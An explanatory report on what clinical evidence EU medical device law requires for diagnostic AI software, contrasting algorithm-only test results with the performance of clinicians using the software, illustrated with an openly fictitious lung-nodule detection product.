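# Algorithm-only and clinician-with-AI performance as evidence for medical AI software in the EU

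## What it means to test the algorithm or the clinician using it

Medical AI software analyses patient data, such as a scan or a heart tracing, and gives the clinician a mark on an image, a measurement, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. Manufacturers usually build it with machine learning, in which the program derives its rules from many past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In radiology alone, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted 173 such products from 90 vendors on the European market in March 2023. Most medical AI software only advises. A radiologist, for example, looks at the scan and the software's marks, then decides what to write in the report.

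A manufacturer can test the software alone, by running it over stored scans and counting how often its marks are right, or test radiologists using the software, by counting how often their reports are right. The results can differ a good deal. The choice matters because EU law requires clinical evidence before the software can be sold.

### The CE mark and the intended purpose

The relevant law is the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which has applied since 26 May 2021. Software is a medical device under the MDR if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The manufacturer uses the CE mark to indicate that the device meets the MDR's requirements.

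A device must pass a conformity assessment before it can carry that mark. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in *Medical devices* that this usually involves an audit of the manufacturer's quality system and, for some types of device, a review of the technical documentation on safety and performance. Independent organisations called notified bodies, which the member states designate, do this work. The MDR has four risk classes, and a device's class determines whether the manufacturer must involve a notified body, according to the European Commission's reform proposal of December 2025. The reform is not yet law, though the European Parliament's health committee has taken its position on it, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

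Much of the assessment depends on the device's intended purpose, the use the manufacturer declares on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation (the process of gathering and judging clinical data on the device). A full statement of this purpose covers the patients, the users and the device's role in care. The MDR defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Two companies could therefore sell the same code under different intended purposes and need different evidence.

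### A fictitious device and one disputed scan

An invented product, NoduleMark, makes the distinctions easier to follow. It analyses low-dose chest CT scans and circles possible lung nodules, small spots that are mostly harmless but are sometimes early cancers. Its intended purpose is to help radiologists detect lung nodules in adults who attend lung cancer screening. The radiologist sees the circles while reading the scan and decides whether the person needs a follow-up scan, further tests or nothing. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of six real products of this kind. NoduleMark's figures are made up but stay within the ranges in that review.

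Suppose NoduleMark circles a small spot next to a blood vessel. The radiologist looks at the circle, takes the spot for part of the vessel and reports the scan as clear. Months later, a biopsy shows that the spot was cancer. The biopsy is the reference standard here, meaning the best available way to establish the truth.

Standalone performance is the accuracy of the algorithm's output with no clinician involved. The scan counts as a success on this measure because the software found the cancer. Assisted performance is the accuracy of clinicians' final decisions when they use the software, so the same scan counts as a miss because the clinician's final decision missed the cancer. In autonomous use, the software's output decides the case without a clinician's review, and the patient would have gone for follow-up because of the circle alone.

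If the spot had been harmless, the software would have raised a false alarm, the radiologist would have been right to dismiss it, and autonomous use would have put a healthy person through repeat scans.

A clinician's veto can remove the software's correct findings as well as its mistakes. How often each happens depends on the human-AI system, which is the clinician, the software, the interface and the rule for combining them, measured together. In one study in the review by Geppert and colleagues, two radiographers (the staff who operate scanners) with no experience of reporting chest CT reached a sensitivity of 71% using a nodule product, against 91% for experienced radiologists working without it. The study had no unaided radiographers, so it does not show how much the software helped them, but it does show that using such a product does not guarantee expert-level decisions.

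### Counting right and wrong answers

One scan is little evidence of accuracy, so testers count results over many. In a hypothetical screening group of 10,000 people, 50 have lung cancer, so the prevalence (the share with the disease) is 0.5%. Geppert and colleagues used the same prevalence, which comes from a large Dutch–Belgian screening trial. In this example, a scan counts as positive for the software if NoduleMark circles anything on it, and as positive for the radiologist if the radiologist recommends follow-up in the report.

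| | NoduleMark alone | Radiologist using NoduleMark |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, called positive | 45 | 42 |
| Cancer, called negative | 5 | 8 |
| No cancer, called positive | 1,990 | 995 |
| No cancer, called negative | 7,960 | 8,955 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. It is 90% (45 out of 50) for the software alone and 84% (42 out of 50) for the radiologist using it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, which is 80% for the software and 90% for the radiologist. Both columns use the same scans and the same software. Compared with the software alone, the radiologist using it raises half as many false alarms but detects three fewer cancers.

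Disagreements on individual scans aren't visible in the totals. The radiologist could have reached 42 by dismissing three cancers that the software circled, or by dismissing five and finding two that the software missed. Only a scan-by-scan comparison can show which happened.

A third column, for radiologists reading without NoduleMark, is needed to show whether the software helps. Geppert and colleagues compared reading with and without software assistance in published studies and found that assistance generally raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. For malignant nodules, sensitivity rose by 3 to 15 percentage points and specificity fell by 6 to 8. They then applied these changes to a hypothetical million people, 0.5% of whom had cancer. Among the 5,000 people with cancer, 150 to 750 more would have it found. Among the 995,000 without cancer, 59,700 to 79,600 more would go on to surveillance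 or further tests. The reviewers rated all eleven studies in the review as being at high risk of bias, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little trust.

For a patient who receives a positive result, the chance of having cancer is given by the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. In the table, it is 45 out of 2,035 for the software (about 2%) and 42 out of 1,037 for the radiologist (about 4%). The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. It exceeds 99.9% in both columns, mainly because so few people have cancer.

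Predictive values change with prevalence even when the algorithm stays the same. Researchers often enrich their test sets with diseased cases because they would otherwise need far more scans to include enough cancers. In one of the reviewed studies, 31 of 200 people (about 16%) had lung cancer. At that prevalence, NoduleMark's 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 46% instead of 2%. Sensitivity and specificity depend less on prevalence, but they are not fixed, and Geppert and colleagues caution that accuracy often changes with the population.

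The results also depend on what the testers count as the disease. The table uses cancer, but NoduleMark's intended purpose is to detect nodules, and many of its 1,990 "false alarms" could be real but harmless nodules. If the reference standard were based on a panel of radiologists agreeing where the nodules are, those circles would count as correct. Counting people rather than nodules can also change the results. If the software circles a harmless scar in one lung and misses a cancer in the other, it scores one success when counted per person, but one false mark and one miss when counted per nodule.

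### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Like most such software, NoduleMark scores each spot internally. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and it circles spots that score 60 or more. This threshold is its operating point. If the manufacturer lowered it to 40, the software might catch 48 of the 50 cancers instead of 45, but also circle something on the scans of 2,985 people without cancer instead of 1,990. Lowering the threshold would not change how well the algorithm tells cancer from harmless spots.

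The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. NoduleMark's curve passes through the point (0.20, 0.90) at the threshold of 60 and through (0.30, 0.96) at 40. The area under the curve (AUC) condenses the whole curve into one number:

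$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{cancer}} > S_{\text{no cancer}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{cancer}} = S_{\text{no cancer}})$$

Here $S$ is the highest score on a person's scan. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing algorithms. But it can mislead a buyer, because the software in the clinic runs at a particular threshold and a high AUC does not guarantee that the manufacturer chose a sensible one.

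Clinicians can also have an AUC if they rate how suspicious each case looks. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the readers (the clinicians who interpret the cases) had an AUC of 0.689 without the software and 0.909 with it. Both numbers measure the readers' judgements, not the accuracy of the algorithm. An AUC in a brochure therefore means little unless it is clear whether it was measured for the algorithm or for clinicians.

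### When the clinician sees the output

The human-AI system also changes with the point at which the software's output reaches the clinician. For lung nodules there are several established arrangements.

In second reading, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, then calls up the software's marks and goes over the scan again. This protects the radiologist's independent opinion but takes two rounds of work. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* gives this extra work as a possible reason why radiologists have been slow to adopt such software. If the radiologist may add findings in the second round but not withdraw any, sensitivity cannot fall below the unaided level and specificity cannot rise above it.

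In concurrent reading, the software's marks are visible from the start, and the radiologist accepts or rejects them while looking over the images. NoduleMark's manufacturer intends it to be used this way. Concurrent reading tends to be quicker than second reading, and the loss of accuracy may be small. In one 150-scan study that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, six readers used both methods, and sensitivity and specificity each differed by about one percentage point. A single study of this size doesn't settle the question. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's 2023 guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, classed most commercial algorithms as concurrent or second readers.

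With the software as first reader, the radiologist reviews only what the software has picked out. This saves the most work, but *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* explains that it also demands the highest accuracy, because the radiologist never sees a dangerous nodule that the software misses. The five cancers in the table that NoduleMark failed to circle would stay missed however good the radiologist was. The pair's sensitivity could therefore fall below the software's 90% but could not exceed it.

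Some triage software only reorders the list of scans waiting for a radiologist, moving suspicious ones to the top. A radiologist still reads every scan, so an error mainly causes delay, which makes time to diagnosis worth measuring alongside accuracy. Other triage software removes scans that look normal. If a hospital used NoduleMark to remove every scan without a circle, the radiologist would not read 7,965 of the 10,000 scans, including those of five people with cancer. This would be autonomous use for those 7,965 people, even though a radiologist would read all the other scans.

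Small features of the interface can also matter. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells makers of detection software to consider the timing of the output, the size, shape and number of the marks, and what the user knows about the abnormalities the software looks for. Any of these could change what a radiologist does without changing the software's standalone result for the same findings.

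### Which numbers count as evidence

Studies show that an algorithm's performance alone can differ from that of clinicians using it. Across the lung studies, Geppert and colleagues found a specificity of 62% to 82% for software alone and 74% to 97% for radiologists using it. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, readers did better with the software than without it, but not as well as the software alone.

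Published studies more often test the software alone than clinicians using it. Of the 421 newer papers that Antonissen and colleagues examined, 57% measured the software's accuracy by itself. About 24% went beyond this to study areas such as radiologists' performance with and without the software, or its effects on treatment, patients and costs. The clinical evidence that manufacturers compile for CE marking is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it is split in the same way.

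Official guidance uses terms that seem to fit both columns of the table. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) separates technical performance from clinical performance. Technical performance is the software's ability to produce its intended output accurately and reliably from its input. Clinical performance concerns whether the device achieves its intended purpose and so benefits patients. The group includes sensitivity, specificity and predictive values among possible measures of clinical performance, but does not specify whether they should be the software's or the clinician's.

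NoduleMark alone has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Radiologists using it have 84% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The question is whether the manufacturer can submit only the software's figures to a notified body, or must also submit the figures for the same radiologists with and without the software.

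## What EU law and guidance ask for

The MDR does not specify whether manufacturers should test clinicians along with the software. The answer depends on how the manufacturer, and then the notified body, interpret a few definitions, a general rule on clinical data and an exception to that rule. Experts from the member states have published guidance on applying these to software, but it can be read in two ways.

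### The wording of the law

Article 61(1) of the MDR sets the general rule that a manufacturer must use clinical data to confirm that the device meets the relevant safety and performance requirements under the normal conditions of its intended use. The same data must support the manufacturer's assessment of side effects and of the balance between benefit and risk. The manufacturer must specify and justify the level of clinical evidence needed, in view of the device's characteristics and intended purpose.

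Article 2(48) defines clinical data as information on safety or performance that is "generated from the use of a device". The permitted sources are clinical investigations of the device, studies of an equivalent device, peer-reviewed reports of other clinical experience, and monitoring after the device goes on sale. Experts disagree about whether running NoduleMark over stored scans counts as "use" under Article 2(48). If it doesn't, standalone results cannot satisfy the general rule by themselves.

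Article 2(52) defines clinical performance as a device's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and so bring patients a clinical benefit, "when used as intended by the manufacturer". This ability must result from direct or indirect medical effects of the device's technical or functional characteristics, "including diagnostic characteristics". Article 2(53) defines a clinical benefit as a positive impact on a person's health, on patient management or on public health. The manufacturer must express an impact on health in measurable outcomes that matter to patients, which can include outcomes related to diagnosis. Evidence that radiologists find more cancers with NoduleMark could therefore be enough, and its manufacturer would not have to prove that people live longer.

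Three of the safety and performance requirements in Annex I bear on the question. Under requirement 1, a device must perform as its manufacturer intends in normal use, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Under requirement 8, the manufacturer must minimise all known and foreseeable risks and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits achieved in normal use. When a radiologist dismisses a correct circle from NoduleMark, the circle doesn't benefit the patient, so a count of correct circles can overstate the benefits. Under requirement 5, which covers use error, the manufacturer must reduce risks that come from the device's ergonomic features and its surroundings, and must consider the users' knowledge, experience and training.

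A sister law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), covers tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood. Its Article 2(41) defines clinical performance as the ability to yield results that correlate with a condition or bodily state, "in accordance with the target population and intended user". The MDR's definition does not mention a user, but this is weak evidence that lawmakers chose to exclude the user. Unlike the IVDR's definition, the MDR's also covers the device's intended purpose and the benefit for patients. NoduleMark's intended purpose is to help radiologists, so helping its users is part of what the device has to achieve.

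### The case for testing the algorithm alone

The most detailed official guidance is the 2020 document on software from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG 2020-1). The group is made up of representatives of all the member states and chaired by the European Commission. The document divides the evidence for software into three components: valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. Valid clinical association is the link between the kind of output and a medical condition, for example between lung nodules and lung cancer, and a manufacturer can often establish it from the literature. The dispute is over what a manufacturer has to measure for clinical performance.

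The algorithm-only reading starts from the words "ability of a device" in Article 2(52). A radiologist is not part of the device, and the ability has to stem from the device's own characteristics. If a radiologist ignores a correct circle, supporters of this reading would attribute the error to the radiologist and would not count it against NoduleMark's performance.

They then need accurate output to count as a benefit. The group gives some support for this by accepting that the benefit of software "may lie in providing accurate medical information on patients", while the final outcome depends on the tests and treatments available afterwards. If so, a circle in the right place is already a benefit. The wording comes almost unchanged from a recital of the IVDR, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims. The group extended it to software under the MDR and added the cautious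 "may". The idea therefore carries less weight for software that reads scans than for a blood test, where the lawmakers endorsed it themselves.

The group also allows manufacturers to use stored patient data. It suggests such data for testing technical performance and considers retrospective analysis suitable for clinical performance in some situations, provided that the data are good enough and come from the target population. A prospective study, which collects new data according to a plan, "may be required" where the output affects decisions about a patient's care or predicts a future state. However, one of the group's examples is an app that predicts whether a sleep apnoea treatment will work, and the group proposes testing that prediction with a retrospective study.

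Another example, on image segmentation (outlining structures in an image), is the best evidence for the algorithm-only reading. The imaginary software finds organs and other structures in CT scans "with the accuracy of a radiologist". Its manufacturer claims it detects liver cysts, compression fractures of the spine and abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery). The group says that a literature review, technical tests that include accuracy and sensitivity, and a usability assessment with the intended users are sufficient to demonstrate conformity. It adds that the manufacturer can analyse existing data, or collect new data in a clinical investigation if the existing data don't cover enough variation, but the new data would be used to test the segmentation algorithm. The group's strategy doesn't include comparing radiologists' diagnoses with and without the software.

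By analogy, NoduleMark's manufacturer could submit the software's sensitivity and specificity, together with a usability test showing that radiologists can find and understand the circles.

The group's section on clinical performance makes relying on algorithm-only evidence harder to defend. Manufacturers should show that they have tested the software "with all intended user group(s)" and that "users can achieve clinically relevant outputs" through predictable and reliable use. A supporter of algorithm-only evidence can reply that the usability test covers both points, since radiologists took part and obtained the output, the circle. The group agrees for some software. If a manufacturer claims no benefit that measurable patient outcomes could express, predictable and reliable use and good usability are enough to establish a clinically relevant output. This reply does not work well for NoduleMark,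 because software that helps radiologists find possible cancers has an obvious measurable outcome.

### The case for testing clinicians with the software

The system reading relies on the later part of the same definition, under which a device has clinical performance only if it achieves its intended purpose when used as intended. NoduleMark is meant to help radiologists, and a test without radiologists cannot show that it helps them. A circle on a scan also does not benefit a patient's health or care until someone acts on it.

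MDCG 2020-1 lists clinical performance separately from technical performance, which already covers whether the software produces accurate output from its input. This also suggests that the two terms mean different things. However, they could differ only in their reference standard. For example, the technical test could compare the output with nodules marked by experts and the clinical test could compare it with confirmed cancers, and neither would need a radiologist to use the software.

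The instruction to test with all intended user groups fits the system reading better. If NoduleMark's manufacturer wanted to sell it for both radiographers and radiologists, it would have to test the software with both. A standalone result would be the same for both groups, even though they might make very different decisions with the same circles.

The group requires tests of the whole system when software controls a machine. For example, if software adjusts a ventilator according to the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, the manufacturer should include clinical investigations of the entire closed loop and not limit the evaluation to the software. Supporters of the system reading can argue that the same principle applies to software that influences a radiologist. Opponents can answer that the group knew how to require a test of the combination and did so explicitly only for other devices.

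The segmentation example is the main problem for the system reading, because detecting an aneurysm is a diagnostic task and the group still did not propose measuring the accuracy of anyone's diagnosis. Supporters of the reading have two good replies, though they don't remove the problem. The first is that the group offers its examples only as general indications and warns that a different intended purpose or healthcare setting might call for a different approach. The second is that "with the accuracy of a radiologist" is a claim about the software's own accuracy, and a claim that radiologists make fewer mistakes with the software would need different evidence.

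Even under the system reading, MDCG 2020-1 does not require a manufacturer to compare clinicians with and without the software, or specify how many users to test or what to measure. The closest requirement is to weigh benefits and risks in light of the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice. For lung screening without AI, that is a radiologist reading unaided. A manufacturer that claims to improve on this would struggle to support the claim without a comparison.

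For software whose declared purpose is to help a clinician, the definition in Article 2(52) favours assessing the clinician and software together, and a definition in a regulation outranks an example in guidance. But the example shows that member-state experts were willing to accept technical results and a usability assessment for at least one kind of detection software. A notified body that wants more evidence would need to base its objection on the particular product's purpose and claims.

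### When non-clinical tests are enough

As an exception to the general rule, Article 61(10) allows a manufacturer to rely on non-clinical tests alone if it can justify why clinical data are not appropriate for demonstrating conformity. The justification has to cover the results of risk management, the interaction between the device and the human body, the intended clinical performance and the manufacturer's claims. The exception is not available for implantable devices or for class III, the highest risk class. If tests on stored cases do not produce clinical data, a manufacturer that has only those tests needs this exception.

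*Article 61.10 Clinical Evaluation based on non-clinical data* (Kearney and Partridge, 2026) classes the results of testing an algorithm on stored patient images as non-clinical data, even though the images come from real people. Kearney and Partridge, who work for the notified body BSI, say that software typically generates clinical data only when its intended users try it in the intended clinical environment and workflow, for example in a comparison with the same workflow without the software. This view is close to the system reading and stricter than MDCG 2020-1, in which the Medical Device Coordination Group lists retrospective studies and curated databases as examples of data from clinical investigations and performance studies.

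In April 2026, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, adopted a common position titled *Clinical Evaluation Based on Non-Clinical Data*. It describes a procedure for deciding whether the exception applies. The manufacturer starts from the device's intended purpose and identifies its benefits and risks, and the parameters that would show whether the balance between them is acceptable. It must then establish how each parameter would normally be measured according to the state of the art. If the conclusion depends on clinical data for any parameter, the general rule applies. The manufacturer cannot justify using the exception by arguing that clinical data are unavailable or difficult to generate.

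Team-NB gives improved diagnostic accuracy as an example. If the state of the art is to show this improvement through clinical use of the device, the manufacturer must provide clinical data. The requirement depends on how the field normally proves the claim, so it doesn't apply to every accuracy figure. The review by Geppert and colleagues found that researchers have often tested nodule software by measuring the accuracy of radiologists using it. NoduleMark's manufacturer would therefore find it hard to argue that testing the algorithm alone is the accepted way to prove that radiologists become more accurate.

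The association also considers that a device can interact with the human body without physical contact, and gives the example of AI that interacts with "cognitive processes". It does not elaborate, but for software that advises a radiologist, the obvious candidate is the radiologist's judgement. If notified bodies apply the idea in this way, a manufacturer could not dismiss the issue by noting that its software never touches a patient. Kearney and Partridge accept the exception in two software examples where the manufacturer does little more than that, but neither product makes diagnoses. One is a diary in which patients with an autoimmune disorder record symptoms, and the other is a program for viewing and measuring dental images.

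Team-NB lists the use of usability data in place of clinically relevant endpoints as a common deficiency. A usability test can show that radiologists notice NoduleMark's circles and know what they mean, but not whether they then make the right decision. In the segmentation example, a usability assessment is the only part of the strategy that must involve users. The member states' experts described such a plan as sufficient in 2020, but a notified body could reject it for this reason in 2026.

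Removing claims from the brochure is unlikely to help, because notified bodies also consider implicit claims. If a company says only that its device produces electrical pulses, but everyone uses such devices for pain relief, Team-NB treats pain relief as an implicit claim. Kearney and Partridge describe an injector used during CT scans to deliver contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up better. Its manufacturer made only technical claims, whereas makers of similar injectors claimed a certain sensitivity and specificity for the resulting scans. Kearney and Partridge concluded that the exception did not apply, because the manufacturer could not show that its injector was as good as the state of the art. Similarly, describing NoduleMark as software that "marks round structures" would probably not free its manufacturer from having to show that it helps detect nodules.

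Kearney and Partridge limit the exception to devices with an indirect clinical benefit, such as those that enable another device or procedure to work. A manufacturer could argue that advisory software has an indirect benefit because a clinician makes the decision. The MDR does not define direct and indirect benefits, so the notified body would have to decide for each product.

A study can also include clinicians without producing clinical data. Suppose radiologists read stored scans in an office, with and without NoduleMark, and their reports have no effect on patients. This study measures the human-AI system, but outside the clinical workflow that Kearney and Partridge describe. Team-NB lists simulated use by healthcare professionals as a source of non-clinical data, but doesn't say whether that covers a study like this. The manufacturer would be wise to settle this with its notified body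 before starting the study.

### The industry's case for stored data

COCIR, the European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment and health software, argues in its *White Paper on MDR Article 61(10)* (2022) for wider use of non-clinical and stored data. The paper says controlled tests have advantages because testers know the correct answer for each case and can deliberately include rare or difficult ones. For many scans, the correct answer is known only later, from a biopsy, surgery or follow-up, so stored cases may have a better reference standard than new ones. Patient outcomes also depend on later tests and treatments that the software does not control. COCIR proposes that manufacturers confirm performance in routine use after the product is on sale.

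These are good reasons to use stored cases, but they do not justify leaving out the readers. One of the association's own case studies, on software that marks possible tumours on brain MRI scans, includes them. The manufacturer first tests the algorithm on a digital phantom, a computer model of the anatomy with artificial lesions of known size and position. Radiologists then read stored scans of patients with confirmed tumours, with and without the software, so this step tests the human-AI system on stored data. The software counts as effective if the radiologists detect tumours more accurately with it.

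In another COCIR case study, the software measures the volume of organs and lesions on CT scans. Before it goes on sale, the manufacturer compares its output with manual outlines and with the patients' confirmed diagnoses, but does not test clinicians' decisions with the software. The plan leaves prospective studies, including a randomised comparison of outcomes in stroke patients, until after marketing. This order is a weakness because the expected benefits include better clinical decisions and less variation between users. The studies before marketing would show whether the measurements are accurate, but the manufacturer would have to assume that accurate measurements lead to better decisions.

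The 2022 paper includes a request for official guidance on the exception. Four years later, Kearney and Partridge wrote that specific guidance was still lacking. Team-NB's position fills part of the gap, but it is the notified bodies' view and is much narrower than the industry had hoped for.

### Why a planned human check earns no credit

Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025), in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation*, rejected the argument that software needs less evidence because a radiologist will catch its mistakes. As part of an EU-funded project to advise on evidence for high-risk devices, they proposed a score to help decide how much clinical evaluation an AI product needs before approval. A product receives 1 to 3 points in each of four categories, for a total of 4 to 12.

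| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical association | Strong, with easy human oversight | Moderate, with difficult oversight | Weak, with no possibility of oversight |
| Technical validation | Broad external testing | Narrow external testing | Internal testing only |
| Medical situation | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
| Function of the output | Informs | Drives decisions | Diagnoses or treats |

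The last two categories form the clinical performance score. The researchers advise extended evaluation before approval if this score is 5 or more, or if it reaches 6 or more when added to the technical score. Suppose NoduleMark's situation is critical (3 points) and it only informs the radiologist (1 point), which gives a clinical performance score of 4. With broad external testing, meaning tests on data from different hospitals, equipment and patients, the sum is 5 and the advice doesn't apply. With narrow external testing, the sum is 6 and the manufacturer should carry out an extended evaluation. If NoduleMark drives decisions, its clinical performance score is 5, and the manufacturer should carry out an extended evaluation regardless of the technical score.

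A plan for a clinician to check the output does not lower the score. Rademakers and colleagues explain that the value of the check depends on the user's expertise and experience, which nobody knows in advance. They add that no rigorous, repeatable methods yet exist for ensuring that explanations of the output help users recognise bad advice, or for preventing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. They are willing to adapt the score if such methods appear.

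This is consistent with the top row of the table, which rewards outputs that a person can easily check, rather than a promise that someone will check them. The researchers' example is segmentation software that draws its outline on the image, so a clinician can see whether the line follows the organ. NoduleMark's circles are partly transparent in the same way, since the radiologist can look at each circled spot. But the circles don't show the nodules that the software missed, and a radiologist can see a spot clearly and still misjudge it.

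The score indicates how much evidence a product needs, but not whether the manufacturer must test clinicians' performance with the product. Still, the score makes it harder to treat the clinician as a safety measure without evidence. It has no official status, although the project presented it to working groups of the Medical Device Coordination Group. In the project's survey of clinical experts, 80% supported the idea of a scoring system.

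The clearest official statement in favour of measuring the performance of clinicians and AI together comes from outside EU law. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators, has adopted ten guiding principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team instead of the model in isolation. Rademakers and colleagues consider the principles relevant to both lower-risk and higher-risk AI. The IMDRF has influence in Europe, and MDCG 2020-1 draws on its earlier work on software. But the principle does not bind manufacturers or prescribe a particular kind of study.

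### Revisions and the proposed reform

The Medical Device Coordination Group has not revised MDCG 2020-1 since March 2020. The European Commission's *Guidance* page lists no revision of it, although the group updated its companion guidance on software classification in June 2025. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, an independent list that includes documents from November 2026, also shows the original version as current. The two readings therefore still depend on a text six years older than the notified bodies' common position.

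The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would amend the MDR to reduce costs and delays. It would widen the definition of clinical data to include published studies of the device that have not been peer reviewed. This would help manufacturers that publish studies quickly, but it does not settle whether running an algorithm over stored scans counts as using the device.

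The Commission also wants to let manufacturers demonstrate safety and performance with non-clinical data alone in more cases, and to promote methods such as computer simulation. This second change could matter more than the first because, depending on the final wording, it could make algorithm-only evidence acceptable for more products. The proposal would also place some software in lower risk classes and have notified bodies examine fewer technical files for class IIa and IIb devices (low-to-medium and medium-to-high risk). It would also change how the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules on human oversight, applies to medical devices.

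The European Commission's summary of the amendments on clinical evidence mentions Article 2(48) and Article 61, but not the definitions of clinical performance and clinical benefit. If those definitions do not change, manufacturers will still have to show that a device achieves its intended purpose when used as intended, and the dispute over what this means for advisory software will continue.

The proposed reform does not apply yet. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, must then agree on a text before it can become law.

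### What binds the manufacturer

The articles and annexes of the MDR are binding. They require NoduleMark's manufacturer to define an intended purpose, show that the software achieves it when used as intended, and base this on clinical data unless it can justify the exception. MDCG 2020-1 and the papers from Team-NB, BSI and COCIR are not binding. The Medical Device Coordination Group notes in MDCG 2020-1 that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation of EU law. In practice, the notified bodies' views matter a great deal, because a manufacturer that needs a certificate has to convince one of them.

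The manufacturer has to justify whatever the law and guidance leave open. If NoduleMark's manufacturer submitted only standalone results and a usability test, it would have to argue that accurate circles are themselves the clinical benefit, and that clinical data are not the accepted way to prove it. The segmentation example would support this argument, but NoduleMark's stated purpose of helping radiologists would weaken it. Adding a comparison of radiologists with and without NoduleMark would give the manufacturer much stronger evidence for that purpose. The manufacturer would still have to justify its choice of readers, cases and setting, because neither the MDR nor MDCG 2020-1 specifies them.

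## Tests of the algorithm alone on stored cases

NoduleMark's 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would come from a standalone test, in which the software runs on past hospital cases without affecting any patient's care.

### How the test works

The testers first choose the cases, which should resemble the patients in the product's intended purpose. The safest choice is to include everyone who attended over a certain period. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. It tested Vara 2.8, an MDR-certified product that checks mammograms (breast X-rays) for breast cancer, on examinations done at ten Norwegian screening centres between 2004 and 2021. Only a few were left out, for example those where the woman had reported symptoms. Vara could process only examinations with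 exactly four images, so the results don't cover women who had more or fewer.

The developers must not have trained the software on any of the test cases, and ideally the cases come from other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 535 studies of image software. Only 31% of the studies used outside data. Where a comparison was possible, performance on outside data was 6% lower on average and 44% lower in the worst case.

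Next, the testers lock the software version and its settings, because a result applies only to the version tested. For example, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* tested the December 2025 version of Diagnocat, a product for dental images, in its factory configuration.

The reference standard can change the result substantially. Screening studies usually count the cancers that radiologists found at screening. Better studies also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening examination that led to no cancer diagnosis but before the next one is due. Without them, a cancer that the radiologists missed counts as a healthy case, and flagging it counts as a software error. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, calculated the AUC of Transpara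 2.1, another mammography product, both ways. For the same scores on the same examinations, it was 0.976 with only the screen-detected cancers and 0.928 with the interval cancers included. The second figure still depends on past decisions, because a cancer that the software flags counts as a false alarm if nobody biopsied it and it causes no symptoms within two years.

The testers should also set the threshold for a positive finding before they see any results, since otherwise they could pick whichever one looks best. Diagnocat gives a probability for each dental condition, and its manufacturer did not recommend a threshold when the researchers asked, so they decided in advance to count anything above 50% as positive. Hovda and colleagues instead reported results at several thresholds. When they counted the 3% of examinations with the highest scores as positive, Vara caught 81.5% of the screen-detected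 cancers and 19.0% of the interval cancers. With the top 10% counted as positive, it caught 92.8% and 38.2%.

An endpoint is the result that decides whether the software did well. Testers have to define it precisely because the result can depend on what they count. For NoduleMark, counting people can give a different result from counting nodules. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, checked for this kind of difference by scoring a commercial algorithm per breast and per lesion on 1,200 mammograms.

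Many standalone tests aim to show that the software is no worse than clinicians by more than a small amount, the non-inferiority margin. If the margin is $\delta$, the software passes when

$$\text{lower 95\% confidence limit of } (\text{software} - \text{clinicians}) > -\delta$$

A confidence interval gives the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. *From Pixels to Prediction*, a review of software that measures muscle and fat on scans, includes pre-specified margins in its checklist for buyers. Otherwise, testers could choose a margin that their result already meets. The size of the margin is a clinical judgement. With 50 cancers among 10,000 people, a margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity would allow two or three extra missed cancers.

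### What stored cases do well

The main strength of these tests is their size. An algorithm can score a million examinations, more than any panel of radiologists could reread, so the tests can include many cases of an uncommon cancer. The Norwegian sample of 1,017,208 examinations contained 7,789 cancers, including 1,812 interval cancers and 250 screen-detected triple-negative cancers, which lack the three usual targets for drug treatment. Seven of those 250 were among the 70% of examinations that Vara scored as least suspicious.

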